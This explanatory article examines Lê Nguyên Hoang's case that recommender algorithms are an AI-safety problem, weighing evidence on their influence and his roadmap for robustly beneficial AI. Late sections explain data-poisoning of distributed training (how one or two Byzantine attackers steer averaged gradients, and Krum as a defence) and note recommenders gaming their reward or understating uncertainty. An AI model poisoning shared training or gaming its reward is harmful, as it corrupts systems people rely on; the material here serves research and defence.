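# Lê Nguyên Hoang on Thinkerview: recommender algorithms and robustly beneficial AI

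## The interview, its guest and the book

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician and science communicator who argues that recommender algorithms are already an urgent problem for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. A recommender algorithm selects and ranks the videos, posts or articles that each user sees. In his view, AI can have dangerous side effects without human-level intelligence, and recommender algorithms already do because they steer the attention of billions of people. Hoang and El Mhamdi (2019) made this case in their book *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour") and called for "robustly beneficial" AI, which does good even when data are faulty, users are hostile and human values are uncertain or disputed.

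Hoang's name is also linked with Thinkerview, a French web channel that broadcasts long live interviews. The date, title, running time and subjects of his appearance there are unconfirmed. His position in those years is well documented in the book, his comments on an online forum, a 2019 interview with the French magazine Usbek & Rica, and an academic paper of December 2020. However, these sources are not evidence of what he told Thinkerview.

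### Thinkerview

The channel began in 2013, according to *Searching for Sky*, Vescera's 2023 article about its anonymous host. The host, who goes by "Sky", stays out of the frame while the guest sits in a plain grey chair. Conversations last about two hours on average, though the politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon remarked on the time nearly five hours into his. The audience grew quickly in 2018, when the "yellow vest" protests against fuel taxes spread across France and the movement's supporters took to the channel. Vescera cites a Le Monde count showing that subscribers rose from 200,000 to 310,000 that year, and puts the number at more than 1.1 million in 2023.

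Thinkerview says its purpose is to test ideas by finding their flaws and limits, to hear points of view that get little coverage, and to grasp the complexity of present and future problems. On 8 November 2017, two years before Hoang's book came out, it interviewed Laurent Alexandre, a physician and entrepreneur who writes about AI, live under the heading "Intelligence artificielle". The recording's web page, *Laurent Alexandre* (Thinkerview, 2017), carries a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the video for non-commercial purposes if they link to the original and share the result on the same terms. The page also links to CaptainFact, where viewers are invited to find sources and check the guest's claims together.

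As Vescera points out, that check does not appear for people who watch on YouTube or Facebook or listen through Apple Podcasts, and Sky rarely cuts a guest off. In 2016 the Belgian essayist Michel Collon claimed on the channel that Saudi money was paying for camps in which the CIA trained Europeans loyal to the Islamic State. He offered no proof, and Sky did not ask for any. A two-hour interview with few interruptions suits Hoang's many-step argument but leaves a guest's figures largely untested on air. The channel also reaches much of its audience through YouTube and Facebook, two of the platforms whose recommenders Hoang wants to change.

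### Hoang and El Mhamdi

Hoang studied engineering at the École Polytechnique near Paris, earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique de Montréal and then was a postdoc at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2016 he moved to the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university. The speaker page of AMLD, a machine-learning conference held there in 2020, lists him as a science communicator. A later profile, SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, describes him as a researcher in the security of AI algorithms as well. So he came to AI safety partly through explaining other people's research, which he continued to do. According to his own biography, at EPFL he ran a YouTube channel of short courses, another of interviews with researchers, and a podcast on AI safety called Robustly Beneficial.

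His best-known outlet is Science4All, which he launched in April 2012 as a website where scientists and enthusiasts could write about their subjects. Many friends promised him articles but few delivered, so he wrote most of them himself, and later turned to video. The French YouTube channel of the same name had more than 165,000 subscribers at the time of the 2020 conference, and over 220,000 when Polytechnique Insights later published a profile of him, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He therefore depends for viewers on the same YouTube recommender that he criticises as a researcher.

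Before writing a book about recommenders, Hoang published *La formule du savoir* (*The Equation of Knowledge* in English), on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief when new evidence comes in. After *Le fabuleux chantier*, he co-founded and became president of Tournesol, a non-profit platform that collects people's comparisons of videos and turns them into public recommendations.

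When the book appeared, El Mahdi El Mhamdi had just completed a doctorate under Rachid Guerraoui in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, on the robustness of biological networks and of distributed machine learning. In distributed machine learning, many computers train one model together, each working on its own share of the data. El Mhamdi studied what happens to the shared model when some of those computers fail or send false results. A recommender that learns from millions of strangers, some of them dishonest, faces a similar problem. Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, an undated profile, lists his later posts as assistant professor at the École Polytechnique and research scientist at Google, which owns YouTube, the book's main example of a recommender that needs repair.

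### The book

Before publishing the book, Hoang and El Mhamdi announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about advanced AI. Some readers there objected to the working title. Hoang, who posts as len.hoang.lnh, first replied that Chapter 1 now included a section apologising for the title and clarifying the book's purpose, and that the text urged readers to stay calm and kind when arguing about it. He acknowledged that these passages could reach only people who read the book. He later conceded to the critics, writing, "We changed the title of the book".

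Another reader in that thread thought the book did too little to describe how AI could improve the world. Hoang called this a fair point and said that he and El Mhamdi had tried not to upset people with a dark view of AI, though Chapter 5 dwells on the opportunities and even argues that there is a compelling case for calling opposition to AI progress morally wrong. He added that the opposite case is equally compelling for anyone who fears powerful AI. He told another reader that Chapter 7 urges companies such as Google and Facebook to organise research on AI ethics themselves, by sharing the dilemmas they meet and perhaps parts of their code. He expected his readers to come mainly from his YouTube audience, people curious about AI with no background in it. He wrote that public talks had gone well, but that he did "greatly fear" what the media might make of the subject.

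EDP Sciences, which mostly publishes textbooks, brought out the 296-page book in French in November 2019, and the two men launched it at EPFL on 28 November. EPFL's announcement, *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, quotes El Mhamdi on their central complaint, that computer scientists hand ethical questions about AI to ethicists, who hand them back as questions of computer science. The book responds by restating the ethical questions in computational terms so that someone can work on them. It calls the result "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because the algorithms make choices every day whether or not anyone has settled what a good choice would be.

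The same announcement promised an English edition for 2020, but it does not seem to have appeared. Hoang's biography, which mentions a further book he wrote with Guerraoui, calls the translation "hopefully forthcoming". The undated profile of El Mhamdi lists it as "upcoming" under an altered title, *The Fabulous Endeavor: Robustly Beneficial Information*. The change from "artificial intelligence" to "information" suits the book rather well, since its main concern is what people get to see. For readers without French, the fullest sources for the argument are therefore Hoang's forum comments, podcast and papers. *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (Hoang, 2020), one of those papers, put YouTube viewing at a billion hours a day.

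### How a recommender works

YouTube shows its recommendations mainly on the home screen, which differs for every user, and in the "up next" panel beside the video being watched (YouTube, 2021). Both have room for only a few videos at a time, while people upload about 500 hours of new material every minute, according to the figure Hoang used on the forum. Google compares the recommender to a librarian in an immense library. It also reported in 2021 that recommendations drive more than half of all viewing on YouTube, ahead of channel subscriptions and search. EPFL's announcement of the book put the share higher, at about 70 per cent.

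A large recommender can't evaluate every video for every user, so it usually starts by selecting a set of candidates, such as new uploads from channels the user follows and videos watched by people with similar histories. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the user is to click, how long they would watch and whether they would press "like". It combines these predictions into a single score and displays the videos with the highest scores. The system logs whether the user clicks on something, scrolls past or leaves, and engineers use this log to retrain the predictor for the next round of recommendations.

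A recommender's ranking depends heavily on how its designers choose to score videos. In a simplified example, the score is the probability of a click multiplied by the minutes the user would then watch. A lecture with a 4 per cent chance of a click and an expected eight minutes of viewing scores 0.32. A video of two celebrities quarrelling, with a 10 per cent chance and five minutes, scores 0.5 and ranks higher. The score doesn't measure whether the viewer learned anything or regretted the time. The designers could also ask viewers how much they valued what they saw, and double the score of videos that do well in the survey. If the lecture does well and the quarrel doesn't, the lecture rises to 0.64 and ranks first, even though the predicted clicks and viewing times are the same.

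The recommender is retrained on a log that contains responses only to videos it has displayed. It rarely shows a video with a low initial prediction, so it collects little evidence that could correct that prediction unless engineers deliberately reserve some places for untested videos. The data behind its next recommendations therefore reflect its own past choices as well as viewers' existing tastes.

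Part of what goes into the real score is public. YouTube's *Video được đề xuất cho người xem như thế nào?*, a Vietnamese-language guide to its recommendations, lists the user's subscriptions, viewing history and search history, along with location, language and time of day. It distinguishes "engagement", measured by average watch time, from "satisfaction", measured by likes, dislikes and in-app surveys. It also mentions limits on recommending videos that come close to breaking the site's rules or could spread harmful misinformation. These limits overlap with moderation, which Enssib's *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a briefing from France's national library school, treats as a separate kind of algorithm: moderation software looks for unlawful or rule-breaking content to remove it, cut off its advertising income or make it less visible. Even competent moderation does not determine which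 of the remaining videos deserve promotion.

Critics of the platforms use "engagement" in a wider sense to mean any measurable user activity, such as watch time, clicks and shares, that platforms train recommenders to increase. Waag's *Science4All*, a short guide to Hoang's videos, explains their core idea that recommendation is an optimisation problem and that somebody chooses to make engagement the goal rather than truth or well-being. The contrast is less sharp in YouTube's own list, which also counts likes and surveys. But the guide does not give the weight of each signal, so an outsider cannot tell how often satisfaction overrides watch time when the two conflict.

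Hoang's view of the motive behind this choice went further than most. In the Usbek & Rica interview, which Lyonel Kaufmann's *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole* (2019) quotes, he argued that some digital companies, typically Instagram, have no business model beyond seeking as many users as possible. He said that such companies pursue attention and no longer profit, and that much the same is true of YouTubers, including himself. This is wrong about Instagram's finances, because the company made money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. It better describes what engineers and creators aim for from day to day, since they see watch time every morning, while profit comes later and is handled by another department.

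Alignment addresses the gap between such a target and what people want. It means making an AI system pursue what people want from it on reflection, and not a flawed substitute. The definition includes "on reflection" because someone who watches until two in the morning has, in one sense, shown a preference for the next video, but may wish the next day that the software had offered something else or nothing. Many researchers took up alignment with a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hoang applied the word to algorithms already in use, especially recommenders, and called the task short-term alignment.

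In EPFL's announcement, El Mhamdi said that people worry about an AI nobody can switch off, yet millions already cannot switch off their smartphones, because the algorithms in their apps are learning how to keep them attached. The comparison is loose. YouTube's engineers can alter or withdraw the recommender whenever the company decides to, and users' habits can persist without the recommender resisting shutdown. The obstacles to switching off are the company's interest in viewing time and users' own difficulty in stopping.

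## Why Hoang calls recommender algorithms an urgent safety problem

Hoang's argument, which he spread over papers, forum posts and the book, rests on four premises: recommenders choose much of what people watch; what people watch changes what they believe and do; recommenders optimize for a poor substitute for what people want; and fixing them deserves priority over other good causes, partly because the work prepares researchers for AGI. He needs all four. If viewing changed nobody, for example, an algorithm with a vast audience and a bad target would do little harm, and even a real harm might be a lower priority than fighting malaria.

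### 1. Recommenders choose much of what people watch

Hoang usually cited the figures that people watch a billion hours of YouTube a day and that 70 per cent of that comes from recommendations. The billion-hour figure comes from a 2017 YouTube statement, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) also cites. In his December 2020 paper, Hoang gave newer numbers consistent with that figure, with two billion users each watching about 30 minutes a day. He added that YouTube had more daily views (6.8 billion) than Google had searches (5.9 billion).

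The 70 per cent figure comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who spoke at the CES trade show in January 2018. Journalists disagreed about what he had measured. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) and Quartz reported it as a share of viewing time. Cheddar, which interviewed Mohan at the show, reported 70 per cent of views, while CBS News reported "more than 75 percent" of time. The figure had already appeared in the headline of an August 2017 link post, *More than 70% of the time people spend watching videos on YouTube*. Hoang has used it both as a share of views and as a share of viewing time, which differ because a video abandoned after twenty seconds can count as a view.

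Google was vaguer in 2021. The French-Canadian version of its statement that year, *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube*, gives the share as "more than half", while YouTube's English version has only "a significant amount". Neither version shows whether the share had fallen since 2018 or the company had just become less willing to give a number.

A more basic problem is that the share doesn't measure what people would have watched without recommendations. YouTube's home screen mixes new discoveries with videos from channels the user already follows, and some viewers would have found the same video by searching. Hoang reasoned that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their audience would grow by 70 per cent, because of every hundred views, the 30 from elsewhere would stay and the 70 from recommendations would become 140. He called this a first-order approximation.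 It assumes that people click on the extra recommendations as readily as on the old ones, which seems optimistic for viewers with no interest in science. By the same reasoning, a share of one half would give a gain of 50 per cent at most. Recommendations would still account for around half a billion hours a day, so the premise about scale holds.

### 2. What people watch changes what they believe and do

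In March 2020, Hoang and 38 other French science YouTubers published the same video urging people to keep their distance and, if possible, stay at home. It drew half a million views. Hoang estimated that it might have saved about ten lives, and that ten million views might have saved hundreds. His model assumed that 80 per cent of viewers were already careful and that the video persuaded half of the rest, which would be 50,000 people if each view was a different person. He warned readers to take the result with "a huge grain of salt". The model's weakest assumption is the share of viewers persuaded.

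When a forum reader asked for numbers, Hoang pointed to an experiment on Facebook. He dated it to 2013 and said that Facebook had removed 10 per cent of negative posts from some people's feeds and 10 per cent of positive posts from others'. The original paper, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), gives different details. The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and covered 689,003 people. The software hid some posts containing a positive word in one half of the experiment and some containing a negative word in the other. Each user had a fixed chance, between 10 and 90 per cent, of having any such post hidden. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

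People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily vary). By convention, even an effect of 0.2 is considered small.

So Hoang was right that a change in ranking altered behaviour within a week. He went further, however, calling the intervention "minimal" and suggesting that a redesigned feed could do far more. That extrapolation loses much of its force when some users were missing up to 90 per cent of the emotional posts. The study also measured word choice, which is a thin proxy for mood and tells us nothing about belief. (The journal's editor later expressed concern that Facebook might not have respected the principles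 of informed consent.)

*Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) was more careful, saying that the experiment "slightly" changed behaviour. It also cited a Google study in which users took weeks or months to change their behaviour after the company altered where it placed advertisements. One-week experiments could therefore miss slow effects, though learning to ignore advertisements is quite different from changing one's mind about vaccines.

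The best-known fear about YouTube, that it pushes people towards political extremes, is not well supported by the evidence. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used real viewing histories from a panel of Americans. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommender: one picked the top "up next" video, one a random video from the side panel, and one a random video from the home screen. On average, the accounts that followed the recommender saw less partisan material than the real person had, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, an account with a far-right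 history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the side panel within about 30 videos, but persisted on the home screen.

The study is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, at least since the company changed it in 2019, does not radicalise the average viewer. But it measured viewing rather than beliefs. The real viewing histories also include videos people found through recommendations, so they can't show what anyone would watch without a recommender. Partisanship also isn't Hoang's main complaint. A recommender that leads someone from far-right news to football highlights counts as moderating in this study, but it may still leave that person unaware of an epidemic.

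Research on vaccination, one of Hoang's own examples, had a similar result. He noted on the forum that measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, and argued that preventing even a tenth of those deaths through better information would save tens of thousands of lives, though a tenth is 14,000. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* followed chains of recommendations that began with a World Health Organization video. They led to provaccine videos or, often, to videos unrelated to vaccines, and rarely to antivaccine ones. YouTube was removing false claims about vaccines by then, so the result can't show how the recommender behaved when Hoang first complained.

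Two experiments measured attitudes directly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched up to five political videos in a row, choosing each from four suggestions. One recommender mostly suggested videos from the same political side as the previous one, and the other suggested an even mix. The choice of recommender had little effect on polarisation, but a single sitting is much less exposure than years of daily viewing.

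The other experiment gives Hoang his best support. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran it on X without the company's help and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, using a language model to spot posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days of normal use, some participants spent a week with such posts pushed far down the feed and others with extra ones added, though most noticed no change. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group ended about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second ended about 2.5 degrees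 cooler than its own. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

In this experiment, ranking alone changed how people felt about their opponents, and it did so on their own feeds. But the confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group), and the final survey came just after the week ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The participants were also partisans whose feeds already contained politics, and the experiment took place during an election summer.

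Chatbots, which can argue with a person directly, offer a comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, in conversations of about 15 minutes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI moved people's views about five points more than the humans did, but finds no sign of such power outside studies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the steady influence that Hoang has in mind. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single openly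 persuasive conversation.

That counts against the idea that a trickle of slanted material must eventually wear people down. A recommender can also fill a whole evening with one subject, and many of the videos it promotes argue openly. But viewers can click away from a video that annoys them, while participants in an experiment can't leave an open conversation as easily.

Hoang and colleagues argue that even a 1 per cent difference matters when a message reaches billions. This argument works for vaccination, where each extra person protected counts. It works less well for attitudes, since a shift of two degrees in average warmth may change nobody's conduct. The experiments support a weaker premise than Hoang's, that ranking has small, measurable effects within days. No experiment has tested whether years of exposure add up to more.

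### 3. Engagement is a poor substitute for what people want

YouTube's own history supports much of this premise. The company says it learned in 2011 that people often click on a video and then don't watch it, because the title or thumbnail was misleading. When it added watch time to the ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Watch time had faults too. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, an engineer who worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011 recalls that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site, and calls the consequences "unintended—but not unpredictable". The Mozilla Foundation heard from people who had watched "guilty pleasures" or fallen for clickbait and did not want more. Users can object with a "Not interested" button, but 44 per cent of the 300 American adults surveyed for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender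 to Avoid Unwanted Videos* did not know it existed.

An obvious objection is that YouTube had already changed its target. YouTube said in 2021 that it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It used a model to predict the ratings of viewers who didn't answer. For news and information, human assessors also judged whether a video was authoritative, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The company also denies that it profits from promoting worse content. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid material. Piccardi and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of engagement when they ranked hostile posts lower, though their study could have missed a small loss.

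So it is no longer fair, if it ever was, to say that YouTube's recommender simply maximises watch time. That objection applies less to Hoang's complaint about "mute news", which is important information that few people see because recommenders promote other things. Hoang thinks mute news may be a greater concern than fake news, and quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that modern censorship works "by flooding people with irrelevant information". Removing bad videos does not address this problem. Hoang wants platforms to find the best videos on important subjects and promote them heavily, which he expects to conflict at least partly with the platforms' aim of retaining users.

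Satisfaction surveys can't detect the problem, because they cover only videos that people have watched. Someone who enjoyed five football videos will give them five stars and never learn that a useful one about a local epidemic existed. Accuracy isn't enough to justify promoting a video either. Hoang's example is that a video in favour of eating local food may be sound and still deserve less promotion than one in favour of eating less meat, because eating less meat does more for the environment.

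But his evidence that recommenders cause mute news is thin. On the forum he mentioned a video about effective charities by the channel Looking Glass Universe, which got a fraction of the views of her other videos, and one by Bill Gates on health in poor countries, which got fewer views than his videos on climate change. The view counts would look the same if YouTube had recommended the videos widely and people had chosen not to watch them. A researcher would need to know how often YouTube displayed each video to tell which explanation is right, and YouTube holds that data. His argument also raises the question of who decides what is important, which Tournesol tries to answer with votes.

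### 4. Repairing recommenders deserves priority

In early 2020 Hoang argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that short-term alignment should be the movement's top priority, whether or not its members worried about AGI. He said he cared so much about recommenders because he did worry about AGI. Recommenders are easier to explain to engineers, managers and politicians than a machine that doesn't exist yet, so working on them can attract people whom work on AGI will need. He also called them a "perfect practice playground" for researchers. People tend to imagine AGI as a system they will design themselves, he wrote, but persuading the leading companies to align it may be just as hard, and recommenders already pose that difficulty. He suggested that recommenders might be harder to align than AGI, because researchers have to specify the right goal without an AGI to help them.

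Working on recommenders gives real practice for some parts of AGI safety, such as choosing a goal when people disagree or getting a profitable company to accept it. It is less relevant to an AI that makes its own plans or deceives its overseers, since a recommender that ranks videos does neither. On recruitment, Hoang reported that nearly everyone he spoke to admitted after half an hour that they had overlooked the issue. That doesn't show how many of them went on to work on AGI, and some might have gone directly into AGI safety if nobody had suggested recommenders to them.

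One reader replied that Hoang had shown that the work was plausibly worthwhile, but not that it was better than other work. The reader wanted a direct comparison, or at least an estimate on the forum's usual scale, which combines how large a problem is, how solvable it is and how few people work on it. The reader argued that health programmes in poor countries could already use known solutions without any change to YouTube, and that targeted advertisements or campaigns aimed at companies might well do more for animal welfare.

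Hoang answered that the impact of recommenders was "unfortunately very hard to quantify" and cited the Facebook experiment. He added that another forum post had attempted an estimate but its authors had little confidence in it, which he took as a sign of how neglected the subject was. This doesn't answer the objection, because a problem can be neglected and hard to measure and still be a poor use of money. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations was also a weak substitute for a comparison.

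Elsewhere he said the problem's scale was "at least that of any other EA cause", arguing that recommenders affect all the others. But this argument counts the whole value of each cause, when it should count only what better recommendations would add. He was more cautious about whether the problem could be solved. He thought a near-perfect recommender was "way out of reach", though many small changes could help. YouTube has since provided some evidence that such changes can help. It says that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations outside their subscriptions fell by 70 per cent. The same figure suggests that the company neglected the problem less than Hoang supposed.

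Hoang's strongest argument for prioritizing recommender algorithms uses the concept of a risk factor, from Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it. Hoang argued that if everyone follows political scandals while a deadly pandemic spreads, the chance of containing it falls. On this argument, mute news, meaning important information that gets little attention, is a safety problem even without superhuman AI. The argument still depends on how much recommenders, rather than people's own tastes, direct attention to the scandals.

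### The orthogonality argument

Hoang also argued that recommenders might be dangerous in the way people fear AGI will be. He relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's capability does not depend on its goal. The standard illustration is an imaginary AI with the trivial goal of making paperclips that becomes powerful enough to turn everything in reach into them. Anyone who accepts this, Hoang wrote, should worry about the most sophisticated maximising algorithms, which seemed to be recommenders. He said that companies had put far more money and computing power into them than OpenAI had put into GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

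The thesis refutes the argument that software which only picks videos must be harmless because its task is modest. But it gives no reason to think that a particular system is capable or will become so. A chess program's goal doesn't limit its intelligence either, yet chess programs have not gone beyond playing chess. To show danger, Hoang would have needed evidence that recommenders were acquiring abilities such as long-term planning or acting outside the list of videos they rank. When he later clarified the comment, he claimed only that there was no reason to think recommenders could not become AGI, which leaves the possibility open but gives little indication of how likely it is.

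His ranking of the most sophisticated maximisers is out of date. In 2026, AI agents built on language models carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Recommenders may still cost enormous sums, but progress towards general ability came from the line of research that produced GPT-3.

Recommenders and language models have begun to merge, however. Tubefilter's *More AI* describes a YouTube experiment that lets users change their home feed by typing a request. It also describes Elon Musk's plan to make X's recommender "purely AI" and let users adjust it by asking the chatbot Grok. If language models take over the ranking, recommenders could gain some of the general abilities they lacked when Hoang wrote. Users could also say what they want to see, so the software would have less need to guess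 it from their watch time.

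## What "robustly beneficial" means and why it is hard

In Hoang and El Mhamdi's phrase, "beneficial" refers to what people would want on reflection. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) gives the example of someone who prefers cat videos but would prefer to prefer videos about mathematics. Hoang calls the first wish a preference and the second a volition, and wants algorithms to serve volitions. "Robustly" means that the algorithm keeps doing good when something goes wrong. The roadmap, which Hoang revised in February 2020, lists bugs, mistaken models of the world, biased data, unforeseen side effects, conditions that differ from those in training, deliberate attacks, loopholes in the algorithm's reward, and uncertainty about what is right. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, written mainly by Hoang, El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon, adds that algorithms need to reason about their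 own ignorance and seek second opinions.

A robustly beneficial recommender must do more than predict accurately, because it may correctly predict a habit that the viewer would rather break. It must also do more than follow clicks, which record preferences and may reveal little about volitions. Removing harmful videos is not enough either, since a site without any could still bury mute news such as a measles outbreak.

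The standard is demanding, but Hoang asks only for an account of people's desires that is good enough to avoid catastrophes such as severe misinformation or major discrimination.

### Ethics with a time limit

Hoang and El Mhamdi want ethical questions restated in computational terms because an algorithm can apply only a principle it can compute in time. *Our forthcoming AI safety book* describes a chapter on "computational moral philosophy", which brings data into moral philosophy and uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a calculation needs. Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" applies almost literally to a recommender, which must choose what to show within milliseconds of someone opening the page.

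Hate-speech moderation shows what the restatement adds. Many people would say that the public should decide the rules, which would take a method that asks each voter only a few questions. A filter with 30 yes-or-no settings has 2³⁰ possible versions, about a billion, which is too many for any electorate to rank, and real filters have far more settings. The roadmap favours "virtual democracy", in which software learns a model of each voter from a few choices between pairs of options, and the models then vote on new cases. Researchers have tried versions of this for allocating donated food and kidneys.

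### One video through the roadmap

Hoang divides alignment into five jobs and gives each a human name, from Erin, who collects data, to Alice, who acts. A system is often only as robust as its weakest part, so he wants researchers to consider all five jobs. For example, a parent might open YouTube during a measles outbreak, and the recommender must decide whether to show a paediatrician's video about the vaccine.

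The chain begins with data collection. The platform already has the video's views, likes and survey ratings, and could add outside information such as local measles cases. Some of the data will be false, because opponents of vaccination can use fake accounts to dislike the video. Cryptographic signatures would help trace each record to its sender, though they can't prove the sender is honest. More data also means less privacy. The recommender would serve this parent better if it had the child's vaccination record, which the parent may not want to share with YouTube.

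Next, the system infers what is probably happening in the world. Hoang uses Bayes' theorem for this. Suppose that organised campaigns target one vaccine video in ten, that a campaign causes a sudden burst of dislikes 60 per cent of the time, and that 2 per cent of other videos get such a burst. If the paediatrician's video gets one, the probability of a campaign is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 77 per cent. The system should also pass on the 23 per cent probability that there was no campaign, since viewers may honestly have found the video bad. If campaigners learn to spread their dislikes over several weeks, the 60 per cent figure no longer holds and the result will be misleading.

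The third job is to score how desirable each outcome is. One method is to ask people to choose between pairs of videos, then work backwards from their choices to a score for each video. In a common version, the probability of choosing video *i* over video *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)), where θ is a video's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives 73 per cent. The system could then combine different people's scores for a video by taking the median, which is the middle value when the scores are in order.

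One person's score of 5 may not mean the same as another's, and Hoang knows of no general way to put the scores on one scale. The system also needs people's volitions, but their choices may reflect their preferences instead. He suggests that stated choices may be closer to volitions than viewing habits are, but says that hardly anyone has studied how to tell preferences from volitions.

The fourth job is to set the recommender's reward. Rewarding it only for high desirability scores would be risky, because it might raise the scores without helping anyone, for example by favouring videos that put viewers in a generous mood before a survey. Even if it didn't, a recommender that searches billions of videos for the highest score will tend to find those that the scoring model has most overrated. Hoang cites a result he proved with El Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault that if the gap between a measure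 and the true goal is occasionally extreme, pushing the measure high enough makes the two move in opposite directions. He proposes rewarding the system for improving its own data and models, and perhaps penalising it when they report uncertainty, though that penalty would also give the system an incentive to understate uncertainty.

Finally, the recommender shows the paediatrician's video or something else. Hoang calls this component "the real danger", since it is the only one that acts on the world. An algorithm that makes billions of decisions a day and gets 99.9999 per cent of them right still makes thousands of mistakes a day, and hostile uploaders can look for the kinds of video it misjudges and post more of them. The recommender should therefore measure its confidence and request help when that confidence is low. Safety measures also can't make the product much worse, or companies will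 not adopt them.

Hoang expected the roadmap to be "full of gaps and false good ideas". It is most useful as a list of research problems. It offers the least help with the hardest ones, such as distinguishing volitions from preferences and setting a reward that the system can't exploit.

### Byzantine participants

Hoang also wants many copies of each component, so that one broken or hacked machine can't corrupt the rest. EPFL reported that the book recommends decentralisation for the same reason but warns that safely recombining the scattered data is hard. El Mhamdi had worked on that problem for his doctorate.

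In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mhamdi explains the Byzantine generals' problem, a well-known puzzle. Three generals surround a city and vote on whether to attack or retreat. One is a traitor, who tells the second general "attack" and the third "retreat". Each loyal general then sees a majority for a different plan. Comparing the messages they received doesn't help, because neither can tell whether the traitor lied or the other general is misreporting what the traitor said. Computer scientists therefore call a contributor to a shared system a Byzantine participant if it may send arbitrary or malicious data.

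When many computers train one model, a central server sends each of them the current version. Each computer returns a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) to reduce errors on its share of the data. The server usually averages the gradients and updates the model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single attacker who knows what the others sent can make this average equal any value.

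In a one-dimensional example, nine honest contributors each send 1, and an attacker wants the mean of all ten numbers to be −5. The total must then be −50. The honest values add up to 9, so the attacker sends −59. The median stays at 1 whatever the attacker sends. As long as most contributors are honest, the median stays within the range of their values.

El Mhamdi applied this to video platforms, where he argued that about 20 accounts could distort recommendations on a subject if their owners made them unusually influential, for instance by posting early comments that drew many replies. He acknowledged that he didn't know how platforms weigh such activity. A platform that capped each account's influence would weaken the attack.

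Real gradients contain millions or billions of numbers, and a list of numbers has no obvious middle. Choosing the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one attacker but fails against two. One attacker can send an extreme gradient that moves the average far away, and the other can send a gradient equal to the new average, which the server then chooses. Blanchard and colleagues' solution, Krum, ignores remote gradients. If *n* computers take part and up to *f* of them are Byzantine, Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the gradient with the lowest score. The proof requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so ten computers can tolerate three attackers.

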